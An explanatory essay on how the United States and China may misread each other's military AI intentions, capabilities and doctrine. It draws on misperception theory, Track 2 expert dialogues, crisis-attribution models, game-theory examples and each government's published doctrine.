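# How states misread each other on military AI, and what joint dialogue and crisis games reveal

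## What misperception is, and how states talk outside official channels

In international politics, a misperception is a false belief about what another state wants, how it plans to fight, what its weapons can do or how it will respond. Scholars have long studied such errors as a cause of war. Armed forces, above all those of the United States and China, are now bringing artificial intelligence into intelligence work, planning and weapons. Each government has to guess how the other uses the technology, and how carefully, because much of the relevant information is secret. A wrong guess can turn an accident with an AI system into a crisis. Since 2019, American and Chinese experts have met outside official channels to look for misperceptions by comparing definitions and working through invented crises together.

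### Intentions, capabilities and doctrine

Much of the vocabulary comes from the American political scientist Robert Jervis. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) uses "misperception" broadly, to cover wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how others will react to one's own policies. Misperception differs from a real conflict of interest, in which two states may want the same island, know it, and fight over it without misreading each other. Jervis's example of such a conflict is the road to Pearl Harbor. Japan and the United States made mistakes about each other as tension rose through the 1930s, but clearer signals would probably have changed little, because Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than accept that dominance.

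Jervis focused mostly on errors about intentions. In 1950, as American troops in Korea moved toward the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders were still sure that it had no cause for alarm, so they made a second error and attributed the attack to unremitting hostility. Jervis also distinguished a state's motives from the situation it faces. When a rival does something unwelcome, leaders usually decide that they misread its motives, though they may have misread its circumstances instead. He suspected that scholars neglect this second kind of mistake.

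Capabilities are what a state's forces can do. Before 1914 every participant expected a short war. Before 1939 the British exaggerated the weakness of the German economy, partly because they thought it was already at its limit. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, added misperceptions of the capabilities and intentions of third states, which matter wherever allies might join a war.

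Doctrine, the third thing states can misjudge, is how a military intends to use what it has, including who may order an attack, under what conditions and with what checks. Jervis's article does not treat doctrine as a separate category, but one of his examples shows why it should be one. Few people expected the German blitzkrieg to defeat France in 1940. Jervis counts this as a misjudgment of capabilities, but how Germany used its tanks and aircraft was at least as surprising as how many it had. Similarly, a government may know exactly what a rival's AI-enabled drone can do and still be wrong about whether an officer has to approve each strike.

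### Spirals and failures of deterrence

Even states that want only to be safe can frighten one another. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, called this the security dilemma. He describes groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each worries about attack and gathers power to protect itself. That power makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to worry. This cycle can continue even if no group is aggressive or mistaken.

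Jervis drew two models of conflict from this and related work. In the spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility although they could settle their differences. Each relies on threats to keep the peace, and each threat confirms the other side's fear. The teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* add that when the first threat fails, the side that made it assumes it was too mild and tries a harsher one. In this model, states escape the spiral through conciliation.

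The deterrence model starts from the opposite error, in which an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight. The others offer concessions, hoping to satisfy it, but it takes the concessions for weakness and demands more. When they finally issue a warning they mean, it does not believe them. The remedy in this model is to stand firm early. Jervis associated the spiral with the First World War and failed deterrence with the Second, but conceded that neither war fits its model well. He thought Hitler would have fought even if he had understood his adversaries.

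A government that picks the wrong remedy makes matters worse, since threats inflame a frightened rival and concessions encourage a predatory one. Jervis observed that people who argue over the two models mostly disagree about a particular state's intentions. The MIT notes add that the right response also depends on whether the rival sees itself as an aggressor. A rival that knows it is the aggressor is probing and will back off if met firmly, but one that has forgotten or excused its past aggression will take the same firmness as an unprovoked insult.

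Critics have argued that the two models draw too sharp a distinction. In their review of the debate for Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler raise the case of a state that believes it can be safe only by expanding at others' expense. Jervis came to accept that a state can seek security on one issue and gain on another, as both superpowers did in the Cold War. He recommended that governments unsure which situation they are in mix firmness with reassurance, so that a wrong guess would not be disastrous. He admitted that neither officials nor academics had worked out how to do this.

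How much talking can help depends on what drives the spiral. Jervis told Wheeler in 2014 that he regarded the spiral model and the security dilemma as the same thing. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare separates them, using "spiral model" only for conflicts fueled by misperception and treating those that arise from security competition as a different, tragic kind. Experts who correct false beliefs reduce the danger if those beliefs drive the rivalry, but if competition for security drives it, two governments may keep arming against each other even when both are well informed.

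In his chapter of Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian describes the American–Chinese contest in military AI as more than a security dilemma, because both sides hope the technology will change the status quo in their favour. On that view, dialogue can remove only part of the tension. That part is still worth looking for because states, in Jervis's judgement, overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own motives are peaceful tend to assume that everyone else knows it too.

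### What military AI covers, and where the human stands

Military AI has several uses, and a belief that is right about one may be wrong about another. In intelligence analysis, software might sort thousands of satellite images and flag the few that seem to show a missile launcher. Decision-support software helps a commander judge a situation or choose a response, for instance by classifying an approaching ship as military or civilian. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a drone that searches an area for enemy radars and dives onto one. In cyber operations, a program may search for unknown flaws in a rival's network. Armed forces also use AI for logistics and training, where errors are less likely to start a fight.

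Chinese and European experts worked through a case like the ship example, the misidentification of a civilian vessel, in a dialogue series described in *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), published by the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They traced the danger to poor training data, automated decision-making and the lack of any standard way for agencies and countries to communicate after an incident. Such a mistake could lead to inadvertent escalation, in which actions intensify a conflict although the people who took them did not expect or want that result.

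Three phrases describe a person's role in such systems, illustrated here with a ship's automatic air-defence gun. With a human *in* the loop, the gun detects an incoming missile and waits for an operator to approve the shot. With a human *on* the loop, the gun fires by itself, but an operator watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the operator has no part in the individual shot, although someone still decided where to place the gun and whether to switch it on.

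These labels don't show how much control a person has, so two governments could both promise a human in the loop and mean rather different things. An operator on the loop who has two seconds to object may not have much control. An officer in the loop may approve a strike based on the software's classification, and the Chinese and European experts listed overreliance on machine recommendations among the main human risks. The labels also describe a single weapon better than a headquarters. Qi writes that at the strategic level, AI sits at many points within large human-machine systems, so who controls the button is only part of the problem.

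### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks between rivals by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, such as the meeting on AI that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 talks include only outside experts, many of them former officials. Track 1.5 talks mix the two, with serving officials joining academics and retired officers. The boundaries can shift. For example, the organisers of the China–Europe series have proposed inviting people from defence and foreign-policy institutions as observers, which would move their Track 2 talks closer to Track 1.5.

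Track 2 participants cannot commit anyone to anything, which is an obvious weakness. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in such talks, presented this as an advantage in *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from Brookings, the Washington think tank. He said experts can try out ideas while governments keep complete deniability, and they have time for long studies, which officials lack. He also granted that Track 2 can never claim better access than Track 1. Track 2 is similarly limited in correcting misperceptions. If an American academic drops a false belief about the Chinese military, that doesn't change an admiral's mind, and the people who accept invitations to these meetings may be more open to correction than colleagues who stay at home.

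Besides presenting papers to each other, participants use scenario exercises and wargames. In a scenario exercise, they discuss how they would respond to an invented event, without moves and counter-moves. A wargame is a structured simulation in which players make decisions in a crisis or conflict and then face the consequences. A scenario exercise shows what people think they would do, and a wargame partly tests that answer, because an opponent or umpire responds and the player must decide again. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, described both methods in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public webinar. Her American and Chinese colleagues began with simple hypotheticals, which got them away from prepared talking points, and later moved on to games. She said the work was valuable partly because it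 identified friction points, the specific matters on which two sides disagree or misread each other and which later talks can take up.

Those colleagues belong to the US–China Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution and CISS convene and which is the longest-running source of evidence on the subject. The idea arose at a conference in Beijing in July 2019, and the first round was held that October. According to the American co-founder Chris Meserole, the two countries then had little trust and very limited communication about AI. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams have met in neutral countries, or online during the pandemic, and kept the work private for the first few years. By January 2025 they had held 11 rounds. The 13th took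 place in Dubai in November 2025 and again included scenario cases, according to a CISS notice of December 2025. More than 40 people attended the 14th, in Munich in February 2026, according to CISS (2026), and it was still the most recent round in June 2026.

### Where the evidence comes from

Jervis explained why it is hard to show that one state has misperceived another. An investigator must first find out what leaders really believed, as opposed to what they wanted others to think they believed, and then compare it with the truth. For intentions, the truth may stay unknown even after the archives open. Probability adds a further difficulty, because a leader who thought a rival was probably aggressive may have made a sensible estimate even if the rival turned out not to be. Jervis recalled a historian's remark that even the most anti-Russian minister in Disraeli's cabinet would have been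 reassured by reading the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London, but governments that expected rivals to read their messages would write them to deceive.

Expert dialogues partly avoid this difficulty. Each side can say what it believes about the other and hear the response immediately, whereas historians of 1914 cannot question the people they study. Participants may still suspect deception, especially about intentions. Claims about doctrine are easier to check because participants can at least compare a statement about who must approve a strike with published rules.

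The evidence therefore comes in several kinds, each with limits. Theorists can explain why AI might make a rival's intentions harder to read, but not how often it does. Doctrine documents are official, though they may also be written for show. Memos and glossaries exchanged by expert teams show where the two sides use terms differently. Joint scenarios and games show where participants' judgments differ, but the participants are a small, selected group. Controlled wargames let researchers compare many players, or language models, under the same conditions, although those conditions differ from a real crisis. Real incidents avoid that problem, but they are few, and governments disclose little about them.

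Most of this material concerns the United States and China. The two countries lead in AI, and people on both sides conclude that they should take the first steps. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel quoted in the South China Morning Post, wants them to lead in making rules rather than wait for Europe. The founders of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue chose these two countries because, Meserole explained, constructive norms on nuclear weapons had emerged between two powers first and then spread, and they hoped to repeat this with AI.

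Differences in what organizers publish skew the record further. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held a fifteenth annual security dialogue with former officials and experts in October 2025, off the record. Brookings and CISS have published terminology reports and described their scenarios in public, so their dialogue takes up a larger share of the literature than of the actual conversations. Outside U.S.-China dialogues, the main published source is the China–Europe series, which also has Chinese experts on one side. It held four rounds in 2024 and 2025 and a fifth in February 2026. Published accounts of comparable exchanges between India and Pakistan, or between Russia and NATO members, are hard to find. Findings about Washington and Beijing may not apply to rivals with shorter warning times, smaller arsenals or a different history of dialogue.

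## Theory: why AI makes a rival's intentions harder to read

When a rival's military AI system harms a state, that state usually sees the damage before it knows the cause. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a Brookings scholar who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, models how such an event can grow into a crisis. Three other participants in the dialogue, one American and two Chinese, replied to her in the same publication.

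### From malfunction to retaliation

Sisson divides what she calls an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. She lists three types of technical failure and four types of government use of an AI-enabled system that could start a crisis. The system then acts, for example by crossing a border or firing. This may kill civilians, wreck infrastructure or equipment, or damage the natural environment, and the harmed state then responds. The examples in this table are invented.

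| What starts the crisis | Example | Did the government order it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable error in the AI model | A drone's software mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol boat, and engineers can trace the fault | No |
| Unidentifiable error in the AI model | The drone attacks the boat and nobody can work out why | No |
| Unintentional signal distortion | A solar storm corrupts the drone's navigation signal and it strays over a border | No |
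| Intentional disruption of function | A cyber unit floods a radar with false targets, on orders | Yes |
| Intentional destruction of function | A missile destroys the radar, on orders | Yes |
| Accidental or unauthorized disruption | A jammer under test also blinds the neighbour's radar | No |
| Accidental or unauthorized destruction | A local commander sends an armed drone against the radar without permission | No |

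Governments order only two of the seven, and even then they may not expect a crisis. But the harmed state doesn't see the first phase. Sisson observes that states see both technical failures and government uses as actions by AI-enabled platforms. The harmed state can limit the damage at home, fight the military "it identifies as having attacked", or retaliate. Before it fights or retaliates, it has to guess who owned the system and whether anyone ordered the action. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, added in his reply that many missiles, bombers and communication satellites serve both conventional and nuclear missions, so a state that detects one in use may not know which kind of attack to expect.

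The same difficulty arises without AI in cyber operations, where states have both blamed a rival for attacks it did not make and failed to recognize real attacks. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes how the Pentagon found intruders taking data from its networks in 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Iran made the opposite mistake with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at its Natanz nuclear site for more than a year. Iranian officials blamed the breakdowns on faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage.

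AI is likely to make such guesses harder. Xiao and colleagues warn that as systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack, and may mistake failures for hostility. An air force can question a pilot who fires without orders, but it may be unable to explain for days, or ever, why a neural network picked the wrong target. An honest government could then sound evasive in the hours when its rival is deciding how to respond.

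Software also makes simultaneous incidents a less reliable sign of intent. If a dozen crewed ships crossed a boundary on the same morning, few people would believe that each had made a separate mistake. But a dozen drones running the same software share its flaws, and could all cross by mistake within the same hour.

The response can then start a second crisis. Sisson notes that a state may respond with AI-enabled systems of its own, which can fail too or provoke the other side. By then the rival expects retaliation, so it has even less reason to suspect an accident.

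Sisson's model is deductive, and she wrote that her goal was not "to prove or to predict". It shows where a state must guess, but not how often states guess wrong. She also says there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any category of AI-powered crisis, and Sun agrees that there is too little data on real failures of military AI. Sisson suggests that governments could instead set priorities by counting the scenarios they can foresee, or by asking which systems are closest to deployment. Those methods may help with peacetime planning, but in a crisis the harmed state will still have to rely on an impression of how often its rival's systems fail.

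### What outsiders cannot see

A government could prepare for that moment by finding out which of its rival's systems use AI and how well they work. Colin Kahl, a former American under secretary of defense, wrote in his reply to Sisson that a "double-distinguishability problem" makes this hard. AI software with military uses, such as a tool for offensive cyber operations, is likely to sit in civilian networks as well as military ones. An observer can also rarely tell a military drone or satellite that runs AI from one that doesn't. A satellite photograph can show how many drones are parked on an airfield, but not what software flies them.

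The overlap between civilian and military AI can lead a state to overestimate its rival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Those researchers treated the private firm's abilities as an extension of the American state's. They had some reason to, since the Pentagon buys AI from private companies, but Patell and Guest warn that rivals may assume close links even where the links are weak.

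Confusion about what controls a military platform matters most after an accident. Suppose an uncrewed boat rams a patrol ship. If a person was steering the boat remotely, the collision was probably either ordered or a mistake, but if software was steering, any of the technical failures Sisson describes could have caused it. The patrol ship's captain has no way to find out whether a person or software was steering.

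More openness would help, but Kahl warns that the transparency needed to build confidence or check compliance may create real or perceived vulnerabilities and worries about espionage. To prove that a drone attacked by mistake, its owner might have to hand over the sensor records and the software that classified the target. The rival's engineers could use these to learn what the drone fails to notice and how to disguise a vehicle from it. The problem grows as armed forces add AI to more of their equipment, because an inspector examining one system would learn about many others.

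Monitoring an arms control agreement has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and consider it the main reason arms control is rare. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about a possible race to build superintelligence, applies their argument to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It makes an exception for superintelligence, arguing that the huge data centres needed to build it would be visible from outside.

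American and Soviet negotiators faced both parts of the problem when they tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to let the Soviets verify this. Inspections could have helped in principle, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that they might disclose too much about American activities in space.

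### Why an explanation may not be believed

The owner of a malfunctioning drone can still tell its rival that the attack was an accident. The rival then has to decide whether to believe it, which is a version of a question from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the fact that war is costly, so two rational states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon thought it was incomplete to explain wars by miscalculation, as many scholars did, because states can talk to each other. If ignorance is about to cause a war that neither side wants, something must be stopping them from sharing what they know.

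In Fearon's example, two states dispute $100 and would each lose $20 by fighting. If each is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from war and refuses any offer below that. They can't both get $80 out of $100, so they fight. At least one of them must be wrong about winning, so they could avoid war by comparing their military secrets. But a state that reveals its strengths may make itself vulnerable or lose the chance of a successful first strike, and a state that exaggerates them may get a better deal. Fearon concluded that private information causes wars when states also have incentives to misrepresent it.

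Words alone then carry little information. In one of Fearon's models, a state decides how much territory to seize after hearing its rival announce what it would fight for. If the rival loses nothing by making the announcement, it will always say whatever leads to the smallest seizure, whether or not it would fight, so the first state learns nothing. A claim that a drone malfunctioned has the same weakness, because a government that ordered the attack would also make that claim.

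A signal is more convincing if a liar would be unwilling to send it. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops and making public commitments that leaders would be punished at home for breaking. These show that a state is willing to fight, but they can also make war more likely. A government that wanted to show it had not meant to fight would need a different kind of signal. It might ground every drone of the model involved in the middle of the crisis, which an attacker planning a second strike would be very reluctant to do.

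Armed forces also have incentives to overstate how reliable their AI is long before any accident, to deter rivals and to reassure their own public. A rival that believes them will be less inclined to accept that a later attack was a malfunction. A promise that a human approves every strike can have the same effect, because a strike would then look like a human decision even if the approval was a formality, as Sun says it often is.

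### Attack or accident: a worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much beliefs about reliability can matter. The numbers here are hypothetical.

Suppose a drone strikes a patrol ship during a tense week. Before the strike, the ship's government thought there was a probability of 0.1 that the rival would order an attack that week. If the rival did order one, the government would see an event like this with probability 0.9. If it didn't, an accident would still produce such an event with probability 0.02. The two ways in which the strike could have come about therefore have these probabilities:

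- ordered attack: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- accident: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018

Suppose a government sees what looks like an attack, and had put the probability that its rival would order one at 0.1. If the rival did order an attack, the government would see such an event with probability 0.9. If it did not, an accident would produce one with probability 0.02. The government should now believe with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.018), or about 0.83, that the rival ordered the attack. If accidents instead produce such events with probability 0.2, that falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or about 0.33.

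Before the strike, the government is equally suspicious of its rival in both cases. Only its estimate of the rival's accident rate differs, and that changes the odds from five to one in favour of an attack to two to one against. To reach 0.33 while still believing in the lower accident rate, the government would have needed to start with a probability of attack of about 0.011 instead of 0.1. In this example, a tenfold mistake about reliability distorts the government's conclusion as much as a roughly ninefold mistake about hostility. The older literature on misperception mostly concerns intentions, but experts who compare notes on testing and failure rates may prevent errors just as serious.

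Frequent accidents also give a deliberate attacker cover, so governments shouldn't necessarily try to persuade each other that their weapons often fail. Suppose the ship's government retaliates only when it thinks an attack more likely than not. At the higher accident rate it holds back, and a rival that knows this can attack and blame the software. The probability of an ordered attack may then be higher than the original 0.1. If it rises above about 0.18, the government should again conclude that a strike was probably deliberate, and it will retaliate after real accidents too.

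Baliga and colleagues modeled a related problem, in which several potential attackers face one defender who sees only an imperfect signal of whether an attack took place and who was behind it. The defender wants to punish only the guilty party. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more as well. They "hide behind" the obvious suspect. American officials said Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses in a similar way when they attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. The attackers in this model hide behind other attackers, so the result applies to accidents only by analogy.

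Their more relevant finding is that deterrence improves when the defender has fewer false alarms, in which it perceives an attack that never happened. An AI accident that looks like an attack is a false alarm in this sense, so safer systems should reduce mistaken retaliation and make it harder for attackers to hide. But better attribution doesn't always help. Deterrence can weaken if the defender detects more attacks whose perpetrators are hard to identify, or if it requires too much certainty before blaming anyone. A defender that can commit to a policy in advance may do best to respond less forcefully to especially ambiguous attacks, even though its aim is to deter.

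### When correcting beliefs is enough

How often accidents happen depends partly on how carefully each side tests its systems. Suppose two states are each developing an autonomous weapon and must choose between testing it fully and rushing it into service. This table gives one state's payoffs, which are again illustrative, and its rival's payoffs are the same.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
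| State tests | 4 | 0 |
| State rushes | 3 | 2 |

If both states test, each gets a payoff of 4. If one rushes while the other tests, the one that rushes gains a lead but has a less reliable weapon, so it gets 3, while the one that tests falls behind and gets 0. If both rush, each gets 2. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Each state will test if it expects its rival to test, and rush if it expects its rival to rush.

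Let *p* be the probability a state assigns to its rival testing. Testing is then worth 4*p* on average and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so testing is better only if *p* is above 2/3. Two states that would both prefer to test can therefore both rush because each puts the other's chance of testing at only 0.5. If talks raised both estimates to 0.7, both states would test, even though their weapons and aims had not changed.

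If the 3 is raised to 5, a lead over a careful rival is worth more than safety on both sides. Rushing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds 4*p* for every possible value of *p*, so each state rushes even if it is certain that the other will test. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would be better off if both tested, but correcting their beliefs about each other no longer helps, because they have a real conflict of interest.

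The required confidence rises gradually between these two cases. If rushing against a careful rival is worth 3.5, a state tests only when it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will be careful too. At 4, even a state that is certain of this is indifferent between testing and rushing. A dialogue therefore has to build more confidence to change the behaviour of a state that places a higher value on a lead.

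Even in the first game, a state's simple promise to test is weak evidence that it will. Whatever the state plans to do, it gains if its rival tests, getting 4 instead of 0 if it tests too and 3 instead of 2 if it rushes. It therefore wants its rival to believe the promise whether or not it intends to keep it, which is Fearon's problem again. Outside experts have less to gain from a bluff than their governments do, but they may not know what their own military is planning.

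Chinese scholars disagree about which of these situations the rivalry resembles, though neither of the two discussed here uses a formal game. In another reply in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian (2025), deputy director of CISS, calls it a security dilemma in Herz's sense. No binding treaty governs AI. China's industrial plans and military rise make Washington fear for its leadership, and Washington responds with export controls and limits on investment. Beijing sees these measures as an attempt to contain China and deny it legitimate progress. Xiao concludes that rebuilding basic trust is the only viable way forward, which would make sense if both countries were playing the first game.

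But some of Xiao's evidence fits the second game better. Xiao points out that the American AI Action Plan openly aims to win a race against China. If American leaders want to keep their lead and Chinese leaders want to close the gap, each side understands the other well enough, and more trust would not remove the disagreement. Fearon raised a broader objection to security-dilemma explanations. If a state arms and foresees that its rival will respond with war, the security dilemma doesn't explain why the two failed to strike a bargain first. If it didn't foresee this, it miscalculated, and the security dilemma still doesn't explain why communication failed to correct the mistake.

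Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, accepts much of Xiao's description. Each side treats the other's new deployments as pressure and tries to match or exceed them, so both could "win the race but lose security". But he considers the situation worse than a security dilemma because neither side merely wants to preserve the status quo. He argues that neither will make the first concession on military AI, and that recognising common dangers is not enough to stop the cycle of suspicion. Qi calls this competition zero-sum, but his account is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because he believes the two sides need to manage risks together, and in a zero-sum contest they would have nothing to gain from cooperation.

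Formal models of the AI race don't settle the dispute, because their conclusions depend heavily on the assumed payoffs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a positive number that represents the intensity of the rivalry. Safety work slows capability growth, so every state cuts it to the minimum. But the formula has no term for harm from accidents, and a state that accidents can't harm will naturally rush. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes the dangers of the race itself and concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is both preferable and strategically viable.

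*The Manhattan Trap* also treats the race as a trust dilemma, and says that states need less confidence in each other as the benefit of cooperation grows. In the game above, if testing by both sides were worth 10 instead of 4, a state would test whenever it thought the chance of its rival testing was above 2/9, so even rather poor verification might be enough. The benefit is large in *The Manhattan Trap* because a race to superintelligence could end in war or in loss of control over the technology. An unreliable patrol drone is far less dangerous, so this optimism about cooperation may not apply to most military AI.

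States may also disagree about how dangerous the technology is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) treats the harm from an unaligned superintelligence as an objective fact, but suggests that its results would change if states held different beliefs about that harm and could learn about each other's beliefs. A government that learned that its own rushed weapons failed more often than it had thought might find that a payoff it had put at 5 was only 3. Correcting that belief about the technology could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, even if the government learned nothing new about its rival.

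The two Chinese views may each be right about different weapons. Qi describes the tactical level, where both militaries want faster and more effective soldiers and machines, as one of the most direct and intense areas of competition. At the strategic level, he finds both governments wary because AI could make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. A country that doubts its forces would survive a first strike might feel that it has to launch them before they are destroyed. Both sides therefore value safety more in nuclear systems than in small drones, so better information about a rival is most likely to change a government's behavior on nuclear systems. In 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but no comparable agreement covers drones.

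When a lead is too tempting, states have to change the payoffs as well as the beliefs. A penalty of 2 for rushing while the rival tests would lower the payoff from 5 to 3 and restore the first game. If the rival could detect rushing only half the time, the penalty would have to be 4 to have the same average effect. Kahl's problem also makes rushing hard to detect, because a state that can't tell which of its rival's systems use AI will have trouble finding out which of them went untested.

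Promises about the future are even harder to judge. Fearon showed that even well-informed states may fail to reach a bargain if one of them would later have an incentive to break it. Patell and Guest apply this to an extreme case, in which the United States gains a lead in AI large enough to threaten other countries' survival. An aggressive government could show restraint only until it had the lead. A peaceful government could also change its mind, or lose office, once it had the power to dominate. Patell and Guest find that if everyone is certain the lead is coming, the United States would struggle to reassure anyone. Although uncertainty makes a single drone strike hard to interpret, it can help with reassurance. They think reassurance is more feasible if rivals doubt that AI can deliver such an advantage, doubt that the United States would use it against them, or expect to catch up later.

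## Doctrine documents: what each government says and how the other reads it

A government that wants to know how a rival's military plans to use AI can begin with what the rival has published. The United States has issued rules for autonomous weapons, principles for other states to endorse, and strategies in which it promises to win an AI race. China has issued its own principles, and its officers and military engineers write at length about AI in newspapers and technical journals. Scholars and journalists in each country have also published what they think the other's texts mean, so their readings can be compared with the originals.

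### American rules and ambitions

The main American text on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Biden administration replaced it in January 2023. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

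The directive therefore regulates autonomous weapons without banning them, and the word "appropriate" leaves officials to decide how much human judgement a given weapon needs. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains that American delegates at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva argue that accountability stays with commanders, operators and the people who design or approve a weapon.

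The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The government had still published no new version in late September, according to 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, written for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and no report of one had appeared by early December. Officials may have finished a revision without releasing it, but the 2023 text is the latest public version.

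A revision could loosen or tighten the rules. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would reduce the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The CSIS analysis proposes widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that runs a whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. That might bring more systems under review.

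Other Pentagon decisions suggest an emphasis on speed. In January 2026 the department adopted a policy that companies selling it AI models must accept "any lawful use" of them. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, describes how the department then pressured the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. In September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners want it to begin operating by October 2027 and to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. A Chinese officer who read only the directive would see American policy as more cautious than would an officer who also followed the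 news.

The United States addressed a second text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, to other governments. Launched in 2023, the non-binding declaration calls on states to follow international law and adopt safeguards against bias, accidents and unintended escalation. In testimony to a congressional commission, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) counted 47 endorsing states, which did not include China.

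The US government, meanwhile, uses the language of winning in its strategies. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. In the 2025 National Security Strategy, the government vows that America will dominate autonomous weapons, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI.

### Chinese principles and military writing

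Intelligentization is the Chinese military's term for modernising its forces around AI. Xi Jinping presented it in 2020 as the last of three steps. Mechanization gives the People's Liberation Army (PLA) modern weapons in large numbers. Informatization connects those weapons and collects their data. Intelligentization adds software that analyses the data and automates some of the weapons. For a navy, the three steps would mean first a modern destroyer, then a network that shares what its radar detects, then a program that compares the data from twenty ships and recommends which should fire. Stokes observes that China has pursued all three at once since 2020. It aims to basically modernise its forces by 2035 and to have a "world-class" military by mid-century.

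China's best-known statement to other governments is its 2021 *Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Qi, in Xiao and colleagues, the paper mainly argues that all countries, especially major powers, should develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly. China also wants such systems kept under human control, opposes an arms race and prefers to make rules through the United Nations. The position paper gives principles for all states, not instructions to Chinese officers.

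*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, is the fullest recent source in English on what those officers think. It reviews more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, most of them in journals where PLA researchers publish, along with officers' public statements and press reports. Kill chains were the main subject. *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, ran one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen them. Contributors hoped to combine information from land, sea, air and space, coordinate groups of drones and shorten the time between detecting a target and hitting it. One major general wrote of "instant kills". Logistics came second, with articles on managing warehouses and supplying the front.

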